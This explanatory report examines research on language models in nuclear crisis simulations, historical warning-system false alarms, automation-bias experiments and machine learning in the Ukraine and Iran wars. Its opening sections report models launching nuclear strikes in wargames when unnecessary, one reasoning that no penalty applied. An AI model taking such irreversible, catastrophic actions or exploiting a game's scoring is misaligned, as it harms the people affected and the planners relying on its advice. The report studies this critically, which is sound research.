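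In a further test with Alpha far ahead, Touchent kept the prompt in English and varied the language of the reasoning. Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese, a drop that a faulty translation of the prompt cannot explain. But the instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, although it added nothing about the crisis. A government could therefore test a model with one prompt and get a very different result once an officer added a routine instruction.

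Sonnet also launched less often when its reasoning included moral terms. In the original English runs with Alpha far ahead, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs whose reasoning included such terms and in 11 of the 17 whose reasoning did not. This does not prove that the moral terms caused the restraint, because the model writes its reasoning and its decision together. But it suggests that leaving harm to people out of the prompt made it easier for the model to leave it out too.

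### Why the tests disagree

Several models took part in more than one of these studies, so their results can be set side by side.

| Model | Payne: tactical level or higher, per appearance | Jensen and colleagues: nuclear use, per answer | Touchent: launches in English, by situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | Below 0.01% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Not tested | 0.8% | 83–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not tested | 1.9% | 53–100% |

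Part of the difference comes from counting. A game in Payne's tournament passes the threshold if either side reaches it on any turn, whereas the benchmark counts each answer separately. If *q* is the chance of nuclear use in one decision and *n* is the number of decisions, and the decisions are independent:

*chance of nuclear use at least once = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

An average game in the tournament had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the highest rate in the benchmark, 45 per cent of games of that length would include nuclear use. The tournament's results look less extreme when counted by decision, with between 4 and 11 per cent of all actions at the tactical level or above. The exact share depends on how many of the games' final actions were at that level.

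Counting cannot explain all of GPT-5.2's results, however. At least 7 of its roughly 280 actions in the tournament (2.5 per cent) were at that level, compared with fewer than one answer in 10,000 in the benchmark. The difference more likely comes from the situation in which the model had to choose. In the tournament, a model often faced the choice after several turns of escalation, while losing, and sometimes with no turns left. Each benchmark question describes a new crisis, with no earlier moves by the model and no score. In Touchent's test, at the other extreme, the preceding rounds have already brought Alpha to the last step before launch.

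None of these rates therefore measures a model's general willingness to use nuclear weapons. The benchmark is the better guide to how a model would answer a single question from a planner, and the tournament to what could happen if a model kept making choices as an opponent responded.

### Objections to the simulations

Payne's scoring supports the objection that the models escalated because the games rewarded it. Victory depended on territory, not on how many people died, and a concession could only help the opponent. The rules also gave an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, because a threat against cities counted for no more than an ordinary nuclear threat until one side had used a tactical weapon. After that, it counted in full. In the first-strike scenario, the models were also told that "success requires decisive nuclear action".

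Some models launched even when they did not need to in order to win. When Alpha was far ahead in Touchent's test, a conventional attack would have guaranteed victory, because the opponent could not gain anything against it. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2 still launched in every English run. In one Japanese run, GPT-5.2's reasoning included the point that the game did not penalize a launch. The lack of a penalty is a good reason to doubt that the launch rates describe models in general, but it also points to a practical danger, because a hurried planner could ask a model how to win without mentioning the consequences of a launch.

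The benchmark's escalation questions offer one peaceful option and four threats or uses of force, with no way to negotiate on conditions or ask for more information. To see whether this distorted the results, Jensen and colleagues repeated 17 prompts with "None of the above" added. The models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers and 58 per cent of arms-control answers. When they did, they usually proposed a combination of existing options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. For 70 per cent of these proposals, at least one of two reviewers found a match with the model's usual answer. The fixed options therefore seem to oversimplify the models' advice more than they reverse it, though 17 prompts is a small sample.

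The scoring explains the tournament's lack of concessions better than a limited menu of options does, since random choice would have produced about 175 concessions. The scenarios added to the effect of the scoring because they said that a country that backed down would lose its allies or its position in the world. A new tournament could test this explanation by letting both sides gain from a compromise.

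The models may also have treated the exercise as fiction. Touchent presented the crisis as an academic game because several models refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike. A model that launches in a game might refuse in a real crisis. Jensen and colleagues used real countries and found almost no nuclear use, which fits this explanation, but their test differed in too many other ways to confirm it. The results would still be relevant if the models treated the exercise as fiction, because military planners routinely ask about hypothetical wars and a model may not be able to tell a planning exercise from a real emergency.

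The small number of games weakens some findings more than others. Claude never reached full nuclear war in 14 appearances, but that is consistent with a true rate of up to about 19 per cent. Chance is a less likely explanation for the effect of deadlines on GPT-5.2. Excluding its game against itself, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of four open-ended games and all eight games with a deadline, a split that would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. The benchmark has far more responses, but its escalation results come from only 76 situations, and repeating the same situation thousands of times cannot show how a model would handle a different kind of crisis.

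There is even less evidence about how people would behave. Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues did not give their tests to human players. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But people playing a game also know that nobody will die, so the fair comparison would be with human players under the same rules. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with human experts, but only in a conventional conflict. Payne describes those models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, which is a stronger claim than Jensen and colleagues' summary that they "can be" more aggressive. Human players might also have escalated under Payne's scoring, so the tournament cannot show that models are more dangerous than people until someone runs it with human players.

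The models also change quickly, and none of these studies includes one released since mid-2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. Greater general ability does not predict how those models would behave, because the studies measure choices, not skill. Even two older models from the same company, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, responded differently to Japanese.

### Drafting options and making decisions

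Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Even the benchmark's low rates of nuclear use would be far too high for a model that could act on its own choices, since one mistaken launch would be irreversible. But if a model drafts options for a planner, including a nuclear one is not necessarily a mistake, because the planner may want to compare it with the alternatives.

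Leaving out a peaceful option could be worse. If a drafting model behaved as the models did in the tournament, it might offer a president several ways to reduce the fighting but no concession that could end the crisis. The president would still make the decision, but from a list without a compromise. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States privately agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey, which helped end the confrontation. None of the studies asked models to draft a full list of options, so nobody has measured how often they would omit such a concession. The "None of the above" answers are somewhat reassuring, because the models suggested diplomacy and conditional agreements when they were free to do so.

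Inconsistent answers are also easier to manage when planning before a crisis than when seeking advice during one. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one of every five runs of a prompt. A planner who runs the prompt once has an 80 per cent chance of missing that recommendation. Running it five times gives a 67 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, which would show the planner that the model's advice varies. Rewording the prompt or translating it into another language would reveal more variation. A president with ten minutes to decide does not have time for these checks.

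The assessments behind the options may matter more than the options themselves, because a leader who receives a forecast that underestimates the opponent could choose a bad option even from a balanced list. In the tournament, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponent's next action by at least 200 points in 11 per cent of its forecasts, compared with 8 per cent for Gemini and 6 per cent for Claude. Two hundred points separate a nuclear test from a nuclear strike on a military target. Gemini twice referred to GPT-5.2's record of restraint shortly before GPT-5.2 attacked. In one of those cases, Gemini recognised that the apparent bluffing might hide a real attack but still predicted only a threat.

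In a related error, models treated their opponents' accidental escalations as deliberate. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited it to consider doing so. In a real crisis, an adviser that made the same error could present an unauthorised launch or a technical fault as a decision by the enemy's leader. Payne points out that people make this error too, so a model would not necessarily be worse than a human adviser. But if staff relied on the model as an independent check, it might repeat their mistake.

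The differences between countries could affect assessments as well. The benchmark asked models what a country should do. If the same differences appeared in predictions of what a country would do, a model might lead an American staff to expect nuclear threats from North Korea more often than the evidence justified. A staff could check for this by swapping the country names in a scenario and asking an expert whether the differences in the answers made sense.

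Any such check would have to use the same system that officers use. Jensen and colleagues warn that instructions, documents and software tools can make a deployed system behave differently from its underlying model. A classified system might have access to better intelligence than the models in these studies, or standing instructions that push it towards a particular strategy. Outside researchers can use public tests to learn which weaknesses to look for, but not to certify a system they have never used.

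## False alarms and experiments on human trust in machines

In a nuclear crisis, someone has to decide whether the initial warning is real before anyone asks for response options. Warning systems have raised several serious false alarms, and each time people worked out that no attack was under way. None of those systems used machine learning, so the cases can't show how often a learned system would be wrong, but they are evidence of where warning systems fail and how people treat a machine's report.

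### American false alarms from 1960 to 1980

On 5 October 1960 a radar in Greenland reported dozens of incoming Soviet missiles to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that handles missile warning. NORAD went to its highest alert level before officials realised that the radar had detected the moon rising over Norway, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. The echo was real, but nobody had designed the system to handle it. A learned classifier could similarly misidentify any object missing from its training data.

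On 9 November 1979 NORAD's computers showed missiles coming from a Soviet submarine. Ten fighters took off from three bases, and missile bases went on low-level alert. After six minutes the satellites had not confirmed an attack, and officials decided no action was needed. GAO's 1981 report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* attributed the alarm to test data that had entered the live system by mistake. NORAD then built a separate site for developing and testing software.

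This case matters more for learned systems than its simple cause suggests, because their developers would have to produce huge numbers of realistic fake attacks. Any simulation good enough to train a warning system could also fool its operators. Keeping simulated attack data separate from real data may be harder than it sounds, since the Pentagon's investigators never managed to reproduce the 1979 failure, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*.

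On 3 June 1980 the main American warning centres received a false warning of a large Soviet strike. Bomber crews began to board their aircraft, and some Minuteman crews probably received launch warnings. But according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents, the operators became suspicious because their screens showed 2 missiles, then none, then 200. The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD regularly sent messages to check its communication lines, with zeros where a real warning would give the number of missiles, and the chip turned some of the zeros into 2s. It caused similar problems on 28 May and 6 June. NORAD later changed the format of these messages and added error checks.

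The sensors were working during the 1980 false alarm, so a better missile detector would not have prevented it. The operators caught the fault partly because the numbers made no sense. Software that merged the data into a smooth summary might have hidden this.

In one of these alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a phone call in the middle of the night reporting that a Soviet attack was under way. He learned that the alarm was false just before he was due to call the President. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the call to November 1979, but the Union of Concerned Scientists dates it to June 1980.

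Some officials already doubted that the warning system was reliable enough for a quick launch. In a memo from autumn 1979, published by the National Security Archive (2019), William Odom of the White House national security staff called the system "just not good enough" to warn the government of an attack on its missiles. Repairs were slow. GAO (1985) testified to Congress that the system still used incompatible computers and that its central command post had yet to receive an uninterruptible power supply.

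### Petrov's decision in 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system, Oko, reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. Tension was already high because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier (National Park Service, *Stanislav Petrov*). Lieutenant Colonel Petrov, the duty officer, had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he judged it to be false. In some accounts he did not report the alarm at all, while Horowitz writes that he reported a malfunction.

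Petrov later said his main reason was the number of missiles, since he expected a real American attack to use far more than five. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radars showed nothing even minutes later, according to Physics Today. The satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as a launch. A program meant to filter out such reflections had failed, the broadcaster RFE/RL reports.

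A different decision by Petrov might not have led to war, because his superiors could also have checked the radars. His reasoning would be hard to build into a classifier. A network trained on many more reflections might have rejected this one, but his main argument was about American strategy, and the satellite data contained no information about that. He also distrusted the satellites because they were new, and after ten years without a false alarm, another officer might have believed them.

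### Patriot failures and the Vincennes

The Patriot air-defence system failed in opposite ways in two wars. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not fire at an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. This failure was separate from the problem of Scuds breaking up as they fell. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second but stored each tenth as a slightly inaccurate binary number. The error grew for as long as the computer ran:

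*100 hours × 36,000 tenths of a second per hour × 0.000000095 seconds = 0.34 seconds*

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the software searched the wrong part of the sky, found nothing and gave the crew no warning. Israeli forces had already reported the problem, but the corrected software reached Dhahran a day too late. A learned system could likewise pass short tests and then fail after days of continuous use, and its operators' good judgement cannot help if the system raises no alarm.

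During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three people. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the Navy fighter as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents to both human and machine failures, including an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Keeping a human in the loop to approve a system's actions offers little protection if that person's training and procedures favour accepting the machine's answer.

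People can also reject a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The system's data also showed the airliner climbing, while some of the crew reported that it was descending. Teaching officers to doubt machines as Petrov did would therefore not be enough, because that habit can be as deadly as habitual trust.

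### Training on simulated attacks

A warning system based on machine learning needs examples of attacks, but no country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another. Developers can use sensor recordings of test flights, space launches and conventional missile attacks to teach a network what a rocket's exhaust looks like. These recordings don't include hundreds of nuclear missiles rising together while the opponent jams radars and attacks satellites, so developers would have to rely largely on simulations for examples of such an attack.

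A simulation contains its designers' assumptions. If every simulated attack involves at least 100 missiles, a network trained on those simulations may learn to classify five missiles as a false alarm. Petrov made a similar assumption and was right, but an opponent that wanted to kill the leadership first might fire only a few missiles.

An early example of this problem was VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators mostly gave it information that confirmed their existing fears. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, write that this bias contributed to a war scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

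Simulated training data can also make a network's confidence misleading. Suppose developers train a network on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, and it then reports an attack with 99 per cent confidence. Those are odds of 99 to 1, but they assume that attacks are as common in real life as they were in training. The correction is:

*true odds = network's odds × (real odds of an attack / odds in the training data)*

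If the real chance of an attack that day is 1 in 10,000, the corrected probability of an attack is only about 1 per cent. The correction is standard, but here it requires knowing the real chance of a nuclear attack on a given day, which nobody does.

### What learned systems could improve

Machine learning could help identify missile launches and false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data, and compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Other software, such as a program developed for the US Space Force, could use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false missile tracks.

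Detecting faults may be the safest use of machine learning. Agahi suggests that software could look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that indicate broken equipment. It could learn from years of ordinary operation, so the lack of real attacks to learn from would matter much less. In June 1980 such a program could have detected that the warning centres were showing 200 missiles while the sensors showed none. However, the fixes NORAD adopted needed no machine learning, and simple checks are easier to verify.

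Software could also save time. Officials spent six minutes on the 1979 alarm before deciding it was false. A program that made the same comparison in one minute would have saved five. That would be a large gain for a president who, on Fetter and Sankaran's figures, has 14 minutes after radar confirmation to hold the emergency call and give the order. But it would improve safety only if leaders used the extra minutes to check the warning.

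Even a perfect missile detector could not show why a missile had been launched. In 1995 Russian radars correctly detected a large rocket rising off the coast of Norway, but it was carrying scientific instruments to study the northern lights. Agahi notes that judging whether a launch is a threat depends on its political and military context, which an AI system may not have.

### How much an alarm should change a leader's mind

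Nuclear attacks are even rarer than missile launchers among ordinary traffic, so the same problem of false alarms affects warning systems. Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the share of attacks the system detects, and *f* the share of days without an attack on which it raises an alarm:

*chance that an alarm is real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)*

The rates in this example and the table are invented. Suppose *p* is 1 in 10,000, *d* is 99 per cent and *f* is 1 in 1,000. An alarm then means a 9 per cent chance of attack. Cutting *f* to 1 in 10,000 would raise this chance only to about 50 per cent. The table shows the effect of other changes.

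| Situation | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Original rates | 9% |
| System detects every attack | 9% |
| False alarms on 1 day in 10,000 | 50% |
| Two independent systems, both must agree | 99% |
| Two systems, both must agree, a tenth of false alarms shared | 49% |
| Chance of attack 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| Crisis: chance of attack 1 in 100 | 91% |
| Crisis: chance of attack 1 in 100, false alarms on 1 day in 100 | 50% |

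Improving detection barely changes the result, because the system already catches almost every attack. A second, independent system helps far more than a tenfold cut in false alarms, but most of this benefit disappears if the two systems share even a tenth of their false alarms. A single machine learning program that processed both satellite and radar data could cause such shared false alarms, so a government would be safer keeping at least two separate chains of analysis.

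The original rates probably overstate the chance of war. A 1 in 10,000 chance of attack each day is about a 3.6 per cent chance each year. If the true figure is ten times lower, 99 of every 100 alarms are false.

In a crisis, the same alarm from the same sensors could mean a 91 per cent chance of attack, because a leader already has reason to expect one. But a crisis may also cause more false alarms, as both sides move forces and hold exercises. A leader who considered only the first effect could become far too confident that an attack was under way.

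The formula also shows why Petrov's reasoning was sound. Suppose 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with only five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show five or fewer. Seeing only five should then cut the odds of an attack by a factor of 50. The chance of an attack falls from 9 per cent to about 0.2 per cent before anyone looks at the radar.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants in a simulated flight task a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Participants with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it, and they made both kinds of error even though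 other instruments gave correct readings.

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors from over-relying on an automated aid when it was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A warning system that is almost never wrong could therefore leave its operators less prepared for its rare mistakes.

Most early experiments had small samples and did not involve military decisions. In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger one, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser was fully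 trained or still in training, and whether the advice was correct.

Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was about 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, people who know a little about AI trust it too much because they do not yet understand its limits.

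This interpretation goes somewhat beyond the data. The advice was randomly right or wrong, so switching was sometimes the correct choice. The researchers could not randomly assign people's background in AI, which may be associated with other differences. Only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both questions about AI correctly, so there is little data for the top of the scale. The evidence for the effects of the randomised treatments is stronger, but those effects are small. Describing the AI as fully trained raised switching by about 1.7 percentage points.

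### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The results below on whether participants followed advice come from the easier rounds, in which they could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer.

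| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow bad advice. They also paid more attention to the adviser's quality, switching 8.5 per cent of the time for a fully trained adviser and 4.6 per cent for one still in training. The public switched at almost the same rate for both. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference.

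Skill may also explain the difference. The task had only two answers, so the public's 52 per cent in practice was barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and background in AI, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets were also volunteers, and they took the test three years after the public, when AI was much more familiar.

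Kahn and colleagues interpret the third row of the table as evidence that both groups often rejected correct advice. That figure is probably too high. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the cadets' 516 trials are close to the 524 expected from counting every easier round with AI advice. The figure therefore seems to include people who were already right and had nothing to change. The Vincennes case shows that people sometimes reject a correct machine, but this experiment does not reliably measure how often.

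The cadets are closer to the people who would use such systems than the general public is, but they are still students. A warning officer has years of training, knows the equipment and its past faults, and works in a team with strict procedures, all of which might reduce mistakes. But an officer might also spend hundreds of quiet shifts in front of a reliable system and then have minutes to judge an alarm that could mean the death of millions. A survey cannot reproduce that boredom or fear. The test also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

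### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

Trust in machines also affects how an opponent responds to a nuclear threat. A leader who threatens a nuclear-armed state may seem to be bluffing, because carrying out the threat would invite retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether handing the launch decision to a computer makes a threat more credible in the same way.

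The participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, humans keep control of the launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian warning sensors detect such an attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

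| Participants | Perceived chance of nuclear use | Support for defying the threat | Perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 British adults, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| 1,060 British adults, 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 British MPs, 2024 | No significant difference | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

*Differences are for the automated threat compared with the non-automated one.*

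Automation made the threat more credible to the public in both surveys. The first used stronger wording, telling participants that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. In that survey, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary one. The second survey used milder wording, and the effect on support for military action was no longer statistically significant.

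The result for MPs is harder to explain. They gave almost the same chance of nuclear use for both threats, about 39 per cent, but were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, or may have thought it gave them a better excuse to back down. The sample is small, and the difference of 9 percentage points is only about ten MPs, so chance could also explain the result.

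Making the nuclear threat explicit may matter more than automating it. When Putin's warning did not mention nuclear weapons, the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent. An explicit but non-automated threat raised this to 38.5 per cent, and automation added less than one percentage point. In the first public survey, support for defying the threat was still between 42 and 47 per cent, whether or not the threat was automated.

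Participants in the experiment also did not have to wonder whether the automated system existed or was switched on. A real leader's opponent could not easily verify either, and might suspect that the leader had kept a way to stop the system. Answers to a hypothetical question also do not show what MPs would do with allied troops under attack and advisers in the room.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) distinguishes this use of automation from the Soviet Perimeter system, which was meant to guarantee retaliation and left the final launch to an officer. The automated threat in the paper's scenario would instead operate during a conventional war. If its sensors raised a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, a 30-day crisis would carry a 3 per cent chance of a mistaken nuclear launch. At 1 day in 100, the chance would be 26 per cent. The higher rate may be more realistic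 with NATO aircraft flying nearby, since the software would have to tell a patrol from an attack, and in 2003 the Patriot could not reliably tell a friendly jet from a missile.

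## Machine learning in the wars in Ukraine and Iran

In 2025 and 2026, Ukraine attacked nuclear-capable bombers inside Russia, and Israel and the United States hunted mobile missile launchers in Iran. Machine learning played some part, but so did spies, surprise, cheap drones and control of the air. Unlike in laboratory tests, opponents hid and fired back. Most of the figures come from the combatants, who had reasons to overstate or understate the damage.

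### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, small Ukrainian drones struck aircraft at Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, planning began more than 18 months earlier. Ukraine's security service smuggled about 150 drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on cargo trucks. Russian drivers who did not know what they were carrying parked the trucks near the bases. The cabin roofs opened by remote control and 117 drones took off, too close to their targets for the air defences to react.

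Finding the bombers did not require machine learning, because large aircraft parked in the open at a known airfield are easy to see in satellite pictures. Steering the drones was harder, because pilots outside Russia controlled them through Russian mobile phone networks, whose delays make a small drone difficult to fly by hand. A free autopilot program called ArduPilot kept each drone stable between commands, using conventional control rules rather than a trained neural network.

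According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’*, some drones used AI to follow a planned route after losing their signal, though ordinary autopilots can do that too. Ukraine also reportedly trained recognition software on Soviet aircraft in its museums, so that drones could aim at weak points such as fuel tanks. CSIS thinks such software probably helped the pilots, but notes that nobody has publicly confirmed that any drone carried out its final attack autonomously. Scripps News reports that pilots took back control near the target and steered the drones into the fuel tanks by hand. The attack would therefore probably have worked without machine learning, though some drones might have missed.

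Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, including 34 per cent of Russia's strategic cruise missile carriers. Outside counts are much lower. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) puts the likely losses at 11 bombers and one cargo aircraft, and cites US officials who believed about ten aircraft had been destroyed. OSW could confirm 12 bombers destroyed or damaged (*Ukraine deals blow to Russian strategic aviation. Day 1196 of the war*). Part of the gap may be aircraft whose damage was too slight to see from space. No satellite image or video shows a destroyed Tu-160, Russia's most modern bomber, although Ukraine listed the type among its targets.

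The share of the bomber force lost depends on which aircraft are counted. The Insider estimates that the attack put 12 to 14 bombers out of service, up to 15 per cent of the known fleet, and that Russia lost about 20 per cent of its combat-ready Tu-95s and Tu-22M3s. CSIS cites experts who think Ukraine may have damaged or destroyed as much as 70 per cent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. That figure assumes that few of the bombers could fly before the attack, and it is hard to reconcile with the satellite evidence.

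Even by the lower counts, Russia suffered a serious loss to cheap weapons. The drones cost $600 to $1,000 each, so Ukraine launched at most about $10,000 worth for each aircraft destroyed. But the method was fragile. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that a planned strike on a fifth base, Ukrainka, failed because the munitions exploded on the way there.

Russia has since moved its bombers, but they are still not safe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that satellite images now show most of the Tu-95s at Ukrainka and the Tu-160s scattered among several bases. The Daily Beast's *Putin Humiliated as His Irreplaceable Bombers Go Up in Flames* describes satellite images of two more Tu-95s put out of action at Engels air base in July and August 2026. Ukraine made those attacks with long-range drones, so it no longer needed to smuggle trucks into Russia.

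### Israel's campaign against Iranian launchers in 2025

Mobile launchers are much harder to find than bombers. Israel began its attack on Iran's missile and nuclear programmes on 13 June 2025. FPRI's *Rising Lion’s Air Offensive* (2026) reports that about 200 fighters hit more than 100 targets in the first few hours and killed many of Iran's top commanders, including the head of the force that operates its missiles. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that Israel had already built a secret drone base in Iran, which it used to strike launchers near Tehran.

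With Iran's air defences badly damaged, armed Israeli drones could stay over western Iran around the clock. They found and struck many launchers, some of which were about to fire. Israel lost no crewed aircraft in the 12-day campaign.

On 16 June the Israeli military said it had destroyed more than 120 launchers, a third of Iran's total (Benson, 2025, *One-Third of Iran’s Missile Launching Capabilities Destroyed*), which implies that Iran started with about 360. By the end of the campaign, according to The Jerusalem Post, some senior Israeli officers put the loss at about half and others at two-thirds. These estimates differ by about 60 launchers, so even Israel was very unsure how many it had destroyed.

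Iran's missile fire fell sharply, from 150 missiles in its first two waves to only tens in the next ones, according to CSIS. Israel says it prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles, though Iran's 360 launchers would have had to fire almost three times each to launch that many.

The fall in the number of incoming missiles is weak evidence of how many launchers Israel destroyed. Destroying a third of the launchers would, by itself, reduce a salvo by only about a third, so the rest of the fall must have had other causes. Iran had lost commanders and storage sites, and crews may have stayed in hiding. Iran was also running down its stock, and Reuters (2025) cites an estimate that it had used at least a third of its missiles within days.

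It is even less clear how much machine learning contributed, because Israel has not published how many launchers its software found. Recognition software may have helped operators search the drones' video. But the drones could fly there only because Israel controlled the air, and an operator watching a known missile base could recognise a launcher leaving it without software.

### What the 2026 war added

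The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and their hunt for missile launchers was larger than before. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran’s ballistic missile crews* (2026) describes how the hunt worked. Iranian crews kept their launchers in deep tunnels and prepared the missiles there, which could take as little as an hour. They then drove out and set up, which took as little as 10 minutes at a prepared site and up to 30 minutes longer on a roadside or in a field. Drones watched the tunnel exits. If a crew fired, satellites detected the heat of the launch and passed the location to drones, jets or missile units.

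The attackers collapsed some tunnel entrances, apparently in part to force crews through the few exits that drones were watching. Iran also hid launchers in barns, in thickets and under bridges. But trucks had to bring those launchers new missiles, and the trips gave clues to the launchers' positions.

Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher writing for CEPA, also credits prewar intelligence about storage bases and dispersal routes. He thinks Iran's decision to keep its missiles in large bunkers helped the attackers, because drones could wait outside.

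The early results looked decisive, but later estimates of the damage were much less favourable (The Express Tribune, 2026; Ynet, *US intelligence*; Kyiv Post, *US Intel Says Iran Retains Most Missile Sites*; Oman Observer, *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*). Early on, Israel claimed to have destroyed more than 300 launchers in little more than a week, and the number of ballistic missiles fired at the United Arab Emirates fell from as many as 165 on the first day to seven on the sixth.

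| Date in 2026 | Whose estimate | Iran's launchers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | Israeli and Western officials | 60% destroyed | The Express Tribune |
| 12 March | Israeli military | About two-thirds destroyed | The Express Tribune |
| Early April | Israeli officials | About 25% operational, excluding buried launchers | Ynet |
| Early April | US intelligence | About half intact | Ynet |
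| May | US intelligence | 70 to 75% retained | Kyiv Post, Oman Observer |

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. One official may count a launcher behind a collapsed entrance as out of action because it cannot fire, while another counts it as intact. Bulldozers can then clear the entrance and make the launcher usable again. By May, US intelligence judged about 90 per cent of Iran's underground missile facilities to be at least partly operational again, and The Express Tribune's *Iran rapidly rebuilds missile sites, key infrastructure despite months of airstrikes* (2026) describes satellite images from July that show further rapid rebuilding.

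The hunt for Iran's launchers also seems to have become harder once the easiest targets were gone. The share of launchers destroyed barely changed in the second week of March, despite intensive bombing. In a CNN report carried by KQ2, two sources said that Iran had managed to fire and then move its launchers, which made them hard to track.

In November 2026, US officials estimated that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles. Even the lower figure is more than half of its estimated pre-war stock. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, said such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information" (*Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*, The Jerusalem Post). An attacker planning to disarm a nuclear state would need to know far more precisely which weapons were left.

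### Comparison with the 1991 Scud hunt

According to Hoffmann, Israel's 2025 campaign was arguably the first to destroy mobile launchers from the air on a large scale. After the 1991 Scud hunt, a survey could not confirm any of the kills that aircrews had reported. This time, Israel and the United States have published dozens of videos of launchers being hit.

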